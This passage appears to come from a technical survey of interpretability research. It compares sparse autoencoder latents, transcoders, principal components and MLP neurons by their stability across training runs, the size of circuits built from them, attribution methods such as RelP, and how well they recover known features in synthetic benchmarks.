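The unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable latents, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the larger set was active more often in total, but removing it did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to follow surface patterns, and 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

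Few of these latents recurred individually, but the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of the residual stream. A small artificial example from Gerasimov and colleagues suggests why. They put 20 features in a single plane and 80 elsewhere in a 32-dimensional space. Latents for the 80 recurred in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions within a plane can describe the same activity about equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on the seed. In GPT-2 the region is far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% of the stream's, so some of the overlap there would occur by chance.

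Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which autointerp often fails to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A researcher has to choose a width as well as a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight ReLU SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction, so the seed doesn't explain most of the differences between SAEs of different widths.

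They compared SAEs of different sizes by *stitching*, which meant copying a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error again. If the error fell, the latent had supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now included it twice, so they replaced the old latents it resembled with the new one. Trying every combination would take too long, so they split latents into two groups by whether their decoder similarity was above or below 0.7.

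Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller SAE. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features, while a single latent in a large dictionary can combine several. Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, which reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activity. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each of the 49,152 latents in the original dictionary. The latent for Albert Einstein split into six meta-latents: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A small dictionary could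 represent a mention of Einstein by activating latents like these together.

The meta-latents are informative about the original latent. Given descriptions of the active ones, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so the split doesn't prove that the original latent was only a combination of those parts.

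One way to choose between the two versions is to compare their description lengths. At 7 bits per strength, each mention of Einstein takes about 23 bits to encode with one latent out of 49,152, and about 109 bits with six out of 2,304. Sending a separate direction for Einstein takes another 6,144 bits, so the single latent gives a shorter total description after about 70 mentions, even without counting its better accuracy. A separate latent therefore makes sense for a large body of text but not for a few hundred prompts.

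### Why training can end in different places

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will approach the same latents as one trained on all of it, under certain conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, the data must be plentiful, training must reach a best solution, and every best solution must contain the same latents. The theory of Tang and colleagues gives reasons to doubt the last two conditions.

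The last condition can fail even when the activity really is a sparse sum of true features, because, as mentioned earlier, quite different dictionaries can reach zero error. Training can also get stuck before it reaches any of them. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The SAE has two latents, of which only the stronger can be active. Ideally each feature gets its own latent and the error is zero, but training can also arrive at the following arrangement:

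1. Latent 1 adds up the two coordinates, so its value is 1 whichever feature is present.
2. The best direction for it to write is the average of the two features, (½, ½). This leaves a squared error of ½ for each.
3. With that direction fixed, 1 is also the best value for the latent to have, so changing what it reads doesn't help either.
4. Latent 2 is never active, so training gets no signal about how to improve it.

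No small change to either latent lowers the error, so training leaves the SAE with one polysemantic latent and one dead one, although a perfect solution exists. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every division of features among latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent responds to more than one feature. With thousands of features, the number of such divisions is enormous, and different seeds could plausibly lead to different ones.

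The proof assumes that features are very rare, and it doesn't show how often training gets stuck. Tang and colleagues have some evidence that training does get stuck in practice. When they restarted the dead latents partway through training an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower. Their proofs also cover transcoders and crosscoders, so switching to either would not remove the problem.

### Near-duplicates in one dictionary

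Latents can also repeat within a single SAE. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and looked separately at the *dominant* latents, which contribute the largest share of the total activation. A language model read a description of each latent and predicted how three examples would rank by how strongly they activated it. It got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The overall gap is small, but it was about five points for TopK SAEs and not significant for JumpReLU SAEs.

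The result on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a dominant latent had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

They call one form of this *feature sharding*, in which two latents have nearly the same decoder direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder similarity was 0.74. The first was active 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activity on 18 prompts, the two had almost the same effect on its predictions. A researcher who reads only the labels would probably think the latents represent separate pieces of grammar.

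Sharding hardly shows up in the usual measures. Normally only one of the pair is active, so L0 stays the same, and the reconstruction is just as good. The description gets longer, though. If every latent in the GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 had an exact copy, identifying each active latent would take one more bit, adding 65 bits to the 1,405 per token. The dictionary would double to about 307 million bits, and someone would have to label 25,000 more latents, none of which would add a new direction. Comparing it with another dictionary of equal width would then be misleading.

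Real near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact copies. In Zhang and Wang's example, replacing the two directions with a single one halfway between them would leave one fewer to label, but it would keep 87% of the squared length of each, so some accuracy would be lost.

Duplicate latents could also make two runs look less alike than they are, since one-to-one matching leaves the extra copy without a partner. This effect seems minor, because Paulo and Belrose found almost the same overlap when they allowed several latents to share a partner.

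### Maps at different scales

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of the model's true features. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to choose a width that suits the task. On this view, two dictionaries can each leave out units that the other includes without either being wrong, just as a road atlas and a walking map of the same country show different things.

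Comparing SAEs to maps at different scales works well for dictionaries of different widths, since "Einstein" in one corresponds roughly to "scientist", "German" and "famous" in another. It works less well for different seeds, because two SAEs with the same width and sparsity would be maps at the same scale and should show the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that they mostly agree on the major features but differ on the minor ones.

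Differences between runs matter more for some claims than for others. If a researcher suppresses a latent and the model's behaviour changes, she has learned something about the model, whichever seed produced the latent. She learns much less from failing to find a latent for deception, because another run might have had one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, which would at least make this risk visible.

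Researchers can also select latents for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and built a new SAE of the usual size from them. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs to get one, but it avoids the ReLU design's loss of accuracy.

However, stability is easy to achieve on its own. Two researchers who use the same seed will get identical random directions. Principal components also come out the same every time, yet a few dozen of them preserved GPT-2's predictions poorly, and most of those tested in Pythia-70M were hard to describe. They are repeatable because a fixed rule picks them by variance, but a network doesn't necessarily compute with the directions that vary most.

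## Which units pin down the causes of a behaviour most economically?

We can also compare kinds of unit by suppressing them and counting how many of each it takes to account for a given behaviour. It takes fewer SAE latents than principal components, but the best evidence so far suggests it takes about as many SAE latents as MLP neurons.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should give "have" a higher logit than "has". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and researchers measure the gap between the two. To *ablate* a unit, they replace its value with something uninformative, such as zero or its average over many similar sentences. If the gap shrinks, the unit contributed to it. In *patching*, they instead copy the unit's value from a sentence with the opposite answer, here "The secretary near the cars". If this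 raises the logit for "has" above the one for "have", the unit probably carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

A *circuit* is a small set of units meant to account for the behaviour. Let $m(M)$ be the logit gap in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap when every candidate unit is ablated. Researchers then ablate everything outside the circuit, which gives $m(C)$, and separately ablate only the circuit, which gives $m(\bar C)$:

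$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the gap is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0, so a low completeness score is good here, unlike in the circuit graphs built from cross-layer transcoders. If the model has two independent ways of choosing the verb, a circuit that contains only one of them may be faithful but incomplete, because the model will still get the verb right without it.

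### Latents against principal components

Cunningham and colleagues ran an early patching test on the residual stream at layer 11 of Pythia-410M. In this task, known as indirect object identification, the model reads that Alice and Bob visited a shop and that Alice gave someone a snack, and it has to supply the name "Bob". They ran it on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the latents' values, and copied some of them into the original run:

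$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar z_j - z_j)\, d_j.$$

Here $F$ is the set of latents they patched, $\bar z_j$ is latent $j$'s value in the Vanessa sentence, and $d_j$ is the direction it writes. They searched over 50 examples to choose the order in which to add latents to $F$. They did the same with principal components, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence.

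The latents needed fewer patches than the principal components to get equally close, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so a learned dictionary isn't enough by itself. But the sparser dictionaries could not ultimately get as close, because patching every latent still leaves the SAE's error term from the original sentence in place, whereas patching every principal component copies the whole vector. Latents are therefore more economical unless the edit has to be exact, in which case principal components are better.

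### The neuron baseline in sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE latents with neurons on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. Ablating a few SAE nodes destroyed the behaviour, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

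However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's activity, including those of the residual stream and the MLP output, which have no privileged basis. The gap remains when we count the bits needed to name the units. Naming 1,500 of the model's roughly 9,200 coordinates at the places they studied takes about 20,000 bits, while naming 100 of their roughly 590,000 latents takes about 1,900.

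Marks and colleagues also included error terms as nodes in their SAE circuits. Each error term is a vector of 512 numbers, which they say can't be fairly compared with a neuron. Removing the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs severely reduced the circuits' performance. Removing those of the attention and MLP SAEs reduced it less.

They also found a practical difference, in a test like SAEBench's spurious correlation removal. They started with a classifier that relied on gender to tell professors from nurses, then ablated the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender and, separately, the 55 neurons that contributed most. The classifier's output matched gender 87% of the time before ablation, 54% (close to chance) after ablating latents, and 73% after ablating neurons. Its accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 89% with latents ablated and to 76% with neurons ablated. These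 were the same kind of "neurons" as before, so the result is only weak evidence about MLP neurons.

### MLP neurons as circuit nodes

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with actual MLP neurons. They compared these with coordinates of the MLP output, attention output and residual stream, and latents from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with eight latents per dimension. The task had four versions, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each version, they ranked the units using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, kept the top $k$, and tested that circuit on 40 other pairs. The same unit at two different tokens counted as two nodes.

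Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. A neuron's column of $W_2$ typically has non-zero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates, so an effect that can be described with one neuron can take thousands of output coordinates. Much of the earlier case against neurons in circuits came from using output coordinates as the baseline.

With the usual ranking method, integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by ranking the units differently.

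### How RelP assigns credit

Patching each unit separately would give the most reliable ranking, but Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and each would need its own run of the model for every token. Researchers usually estimate the effects instead. *Attribution patching* multiplies the change in a unit's value by the gradient, the rate at which the logit gap responds to a very small change in that unit. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units.

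This can go badly wrong when the response isn't a straight line. Suppose the logit gap rises with a unit's value until both reach 1, and then stays flat. If the unit's value is 0 in one sentence and 2 in the other, the true effect is 1. The three methods estimate it as follows:

- Attribution patching uses the gradient at 2, where the response is flat. The estimate is 2 × 0 = 0.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is about 2 × ½ = 1. Each point needs its own backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten.
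- RelP, short for relevance patching, starts from the fact that an input of 2 produced an output of 1, and treats the function as multiplication by a fixed ½. The estimate is 2 × ½ = 1, from one backward pass.

RelP can be less accurate than integrated gradients. If the unit's value had changed from 1 to 2, integrated gradients would have given the true effect, 0, but RelP would have given ½.

In a transformer, RelP treats the activation function's multiplier, the attention weights and the scale used for normalisation as fixed. Gated MLPs need an extra step because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP halves the gradient so that the credit adds up to 12. Otherwise, credit would double every time a path passed through an MLP. These changes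 affect only the ranking, and the researchers test the resulting circuit in the unmodified model.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared their method's estimates with the effects of real patching on the indirect-object task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, against 0.006 for attribution patching. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of an output, so this doesn't show that RelP ranks individual neurons equally well. On SAE latents in Pythia-70M, RelP and integrated gradients found circuits of similar faithfulness.

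RelP considerably improved the results for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. RelP improved the results only slightly for MLP-output SAEs and not at all for residual-stream SAEs, so the gap between neurons and MLP-output SAE latents closed. These circuits contain only MLP units, so the 200 neurons produce the behaviour together with all the model's attention heads, which were not ablated.

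The neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues ranked units without using the second sentence of each pair, although the test still used the same simple sentence patterns. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues describe the neurons in these models as approaching or competitive with SAEs, which is a weaker claim than saying they tied. Widening the 2B model's SAEs from about 16,000 latents per layer to 65,000 made little difference to their circuit size.

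RelP's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of unit. On a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs in Llama 3.1, RelP and one version of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08.

### Finding the capital of Texas

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also studied a question that takes two steps to answer: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had previously used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to trace this reasoning in one of their models. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

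They excluded 12 neurons that were active on every prompt, then kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand because their automatic descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in the CLT study.

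Strengthening or suppressing a group of neurons changed the model's answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. But the researchers chose the strength of each group's intervention from a wide range, and their account leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Finding the other 23 also took human judgement, and counting nodes doesn't measure that work.

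### What does a node cost?

Arora and colleagues' comparison somewhat favoured the SAEs. Following Marks and colleagues, they let SAE circuits include error terms, which neurons don't have, and counted each one as a single node. In Llama, each error term has 4,096 numbers, which take 32,768 bits to send at 8 bits each. "The secretaries near the cars" has six tokens, including the marker that opens the text, so across 32 layers the MLP-output SAEs have 192 possible error terms, almost as many as there are neurons in a near-perfect circuit.

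Apart from the error terms, counting nodes is a nearly fair measure of what it takes to name them:

| Unit in Llama 3.1 8B | Number to choose from | Bits to name one |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output coordinate | 131,072 | 17.0 |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | 18.8 |
| MLP neuron, with its sign | 917,504 | 19.8 |
| Latent of an MLP-output SAE | 1,048,576 | 20.0 |

Naming 200 neurons takes about 3,760 bits, and naming 200 latents takes 4,000. Specifying the token adds 2.6 bits per node for either kind.

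Specifying connections takes far more bits than specifying nodes. Arora and colleagues traced the roughly 500,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness. Identifying those connections takes about 360,000 bits, compared with 18,800 for the neurons. The researchers didn't run this test on SAE latents, which might need fewer connections.

Labels also take more bits than names. The 28-word description of a "search" latent, discussed earlier, takes about 550 bits. At that length, the labels for a 200-node circuit take 110,000 bits. A neuron takes 1.2 fewer bits to name than a latent, but one extra word in its label would cancel that advantage.

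Many neurons need longer labels. The highest-scoring neuron in one agreement circuit is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Automatic labels can also fail to describe what a neuron does in a circuit. In a test on addition, one neuron's contribution separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, but its label described the word "and" before lists.

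A researcher needs only the part of the neuron's label about plural subjects to explain why the model wrote "have", but she needs the whole label to predict what else would change if she removed the neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder latents when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly harder when judged across their full range of activations. In one of their examples, latents need fewer labels than neurons. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, each with several meanings and none specific to red. The transcoder's latents each combine two to four neurons, and some respond only to red, so one short label can replace three long ones.

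In other cases, latents add little beyond neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. The only transcoder latents with strong causal effects were near-copies of these neurons. Ablating their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### The missing comparison with cross-layer transcoders

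In their CLT study, Ameisen and colleagues found that latents did much better than neurons, but only after they set every neuron below a cut-off to zero. Arora and colleagues object that circuit tracing doesn't require a cut-off. A researcher can run the model with all its neurons intact and then use attribution to choose which ones to report. They think the CLT study should have used the same tracing method with neurons in place of latents.

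A convincing reply would require tracing the same prompts in the same model with both kinds of unit, ranking the units by the same attribution method. Both circuits would have to be tested by ablation in the original model, with error terms excluded or counted toward circuit size. The results would have to show that CLT circuits are equally faithful with fewer bits, even when the labels are counted. A higher replacement score wouldn't be enough, because much of CLTs' advantage on that score comes from taking fewer steps.

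Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison with per-layer transcoders on 30 prompts. At an L0 between 10 and 100, transcoders from Gemma Scope had higher replacement scores than circuits of the most active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

They also confirmed that keeping only the most active neurons, with no other change, replaces the MLPs poorly. When they added the learned linear correction mentioned earlier, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still higher. The correction is dense and has no labels, like a skip transcoder's matrix. Still, the result suggests the neurons did badly in the CLT study partly because nothing corrected for the activity below the cut-off.

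### Do the same units recur across examples?

A circuit averaged over many examples may be a poor description of any one of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers found the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. They compared neurons with the latents of residual-stream SAEs in Gemma-2-2B, using a form of integrated gradients:

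| Average over six tasks | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Latents recurred more often than neurons, but most of the difference came from addition, where the share was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages are about 12.6% for latents and 10.5% for neurons. Both kinds of circuit were about equally specific to their task.

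The tenfold difference in size is largely a result of the design, so it isn't a clear win for latents. The top 10% of neurons was a share of all 239,616, or about 24,000 per example, while the top 10% of latents was a share of only those with a non-zero score, or between 1,100 and 3,100 per example. The researchers didn't test whether the best 226 neurons would do as much damage as the 226 latents. The result for agreement in Llama suggests that far fewer than 2,242 neurons might be enough, at least on simple tasks.

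The ablations may also have understated the latents' importance, because the researchers kept each SAE's error term at its value from the intact run. These error terms accounted for between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer, so they could still pass correct information to later layers.

Units that recur across examples may also have little effect on the answer. In the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 latents common to most examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence pattern, while the latents that pick out the correct name vary between examples.

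The choice of attribution method also changes which units are included in the circuit. Across the five models in the study, the neuron circuits that RelP and integrated gradients found for the same task overlapped by an average of only 16%, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Although neurons don't depend on a random seed, two researchers using different methods to study the same behaviour in the same model can still report mostly different neurons.

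## Which methods recover units that are known in advance?

Circuit tests can show that a unit matters to a behaviour, but not that it is one of the network's own units. To test that, researchers need a case where the units are known in advance. They can build artificial activity from directions they chose themselves, or train a language model whose neurons are unusually easy to interpret and treat those neurons as the correct units.

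### Scoring a match

The usual score is mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each of the $N$ true directions $u_i$, one finds the most similar learned direction $r_j$, then averages:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

Suppose the true feature directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an SAE has learned (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The features' best matches have cosine similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. Another SAE has learned (0.71, 0.71, 0), which merges the two features, and (0, 0, 1), which matches neither. The merged latent is the best match for both features, so the MMCS is 0.71 even though the SAE hasn't separated them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this by matching each feature to a different latent. One feature is then matched to (0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0, and the score drops to 0.35.

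MMCS also has a chance level that depends on the number of dimensions and the number of directions. In 100 dimensions, 3,200 random directions would score about 0.35 against any set of true directions. In 256 dimensions, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the tests with frozen dictionaries, built artificial activations by adding up a few of 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions:

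$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i.$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. On average 20 features were active. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had the correct width and sparsity, which are unknown for a real model.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. (A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that its first few latents can reconstruct the activity on their own, as can successively larger groups of latents.) BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three SAEs that recovered almost no features still explained about 67% of the variance.

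Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible but a little odd, since the number of active features in the data varied from sample to sample and TopK was the only design that couldn't adjust its own number to match.

The features also interfere strongly with one another. When an activation is projected onto an inactive feature's direction, the 20 active features typically move the result nearly 0.5 away from zero. Almost 3,200 features are inactive, so about 50 of them will have projections as high as a typical active feature's. Even an encoder with the true directions would therefore often pick the wrong latents, which makes it less surprising that wrong directions can reconstruct the data fairly well.

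In a second version, some features were active about once in 16 samples and others once in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, except that Matryoshka missed some of the most common and found a few of medium frequency instead.

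These percentages count every feature equally, whether rare or common. If the recovered features are the most common ones, recovering 7–9% of features covers 50–59% of all the times any feature is active, and TopK's 43% covers nearly 99%. TopK's result is therefore much better than it sounds for describing typical activity, but still poor for finding a particular rare feature. Explained variance didn't distinguish TopK from the other designs.

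Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's lead is an artefact of the artificial data, because on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, frozen versions of TopK had scores competitive with the trained version's. But by their own argument, those scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the right directions, so TopK might still be better at finding them in real models.

A smaller experiment shows even more clearly that an SAE can have low reconstruction error without recovering the known features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy network that stores 22 features well in eight dimensions, and SAEs with 128 latents. With about four latents active, TopK recovered all 22 features with a cosine of at least 0.9 in every run, while the older design with a sparsity penalty recovered 77%. With 13 active, TopK's error was about a tenth of the older design's at a similar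 L0, but it recovered only 11% of the features, about as many as 128 random directions would match by chance in eight dimensions.

### Features that belong together

Independent features are unrealistic because concepts in text are related. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of them belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. For example, "dog" and "bird" are both kinds of animal, but no animal is both. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

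This benchmark is less crowded than the data with 100 dimensions. Interference is typically about 0.2 times a feature's strength, so almost no inactive feature appears as strong as an active one. Ordinary classifiers trained with the right labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, which shows that the information needed to detect them is available. The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88.

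The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers. They used labels and a threshold tuned for each feature, while an SAE latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. Training can also reward a narrow SAE for blending features when it has too few latents to represent them separately. Still, every feature here is a single direction, as SAE theory assumes, so a mismatch between real networks and the theory can't explain the shortfall.

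Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. These SAEs choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution, and search again in what is left. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because they were fitting the accidental overlaps between directions. This supports Bricken and colleagues' worry that a strong encoder can find structure the network doesn't use, although the stronger encoder that O'Neill and colleagues tested works differently.

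Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark:

| Design | Variance explained, $k=20$ | MMCS, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | MMCS, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka ranks last here but ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study. The two studies used different recovery scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka an extra training term to revive its inactive latents. They didn't test plain TopK, so TopK's lead here hasn't been independently checked. Neither ranking is a good reason to choose a design for a language model.

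Data with known units can also be used to check whether tests of SAEs are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark and ran artificial versions of several SAEBench tests on them. Sparse probing with 16 latents was above 99% accurate for almost every SAE, although their one-to-one recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal was less reliable. An ideal SAE, with the true directions and activations, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and when the test suppressed 500 latents instead of 10, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Karvonen and colleagues found wide margins between trained and random models on both tests. The margin on sparse probing deserves more weight, because probing scores generally rose with recovery in Chanin's experiments.

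### Older methods on a known answer

Principal components, ICA and k-means rarely appear in these tests. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) tests all three on artificial user profiles that mix known patterns of behaviour. PCA recovered almost none of the patterns when the profiles had few dimensions, because its components must be perpendicular and the patterns weren't. K-means recovered about 80%, which tied with the SAE in the smallest space (16 dimensions). The SAE matched or beat every other method on this measure.

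ICA had the clearest individual units, but fewer of its directions closely matched the true ones. The paper attributes the clarity to the patterns occurring independently of one another, as ICA assumes. Concepts in text don't occur independently, so ICA would probably lose some of this advantage there. SAE results should be discounted for the same reason when the artificial data is a sparse sum of directions, because SAEs assume that structure.

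### A language model with sparse neurons

Korznikov and colleagues designed the Sparse Transformer, the five-layer model mentioned earlier, so that the units to recover would be known in a model that processes real text. Only eight neurons in each MLP can be active on a token, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

In a detection test on 100 of the neurons, GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss. Its accuracy was 66.7% for neurons from a dense model with the same number of neurons, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than width. One neuron responds to planning verbs, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

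The circuits are small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability, and ablating them cut that probability to a fifth. Of the 16 prompts tested, 15 reached 95%, with a median of 12 neurons. These results make it reasonable to check other methods against these neurons, though some of the neurons may still be unclear.

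On the middle layer, the transcoder was more accurate than the SAE, as reported earlier, and also better at finding the neurons. Its output directions matched the neurons' directions with an MMCS of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions. The transcoder's score was about twice as far above the chance level of 0.24 as the SAE's.

Even so, a cosine of 0.709 means an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far from exact recovery. Part of the shortfall may come from the roughly 3.5% of neurons that are almost never active, because MMCS gives them the same weight as the most active ones.

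Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with other sparsity settings, with three random starts each:

| Setting | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder MMCS | SAE MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.0094 | 0.0358 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.0237 | 0.0681 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.0099 | 0.0451 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
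| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.0361 | 0.0528 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The Matryoshka transcoder has almost the same reconstruction error as the ordinary TopK SAE, yet its directions are closer to the neurons' (0.559 against 0.464). So better reconstruction doesn't fully explain the transcoder's better recovery.

### Why did the transcoder win?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can learn directions that merely make the output easy to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does across all its inputs. They also argue that the transcoder's advantage doesn't depend on having the same form as this MLP, since it still outperforms the SAE when a different number of active latents or a different sparsity method breaks that match.

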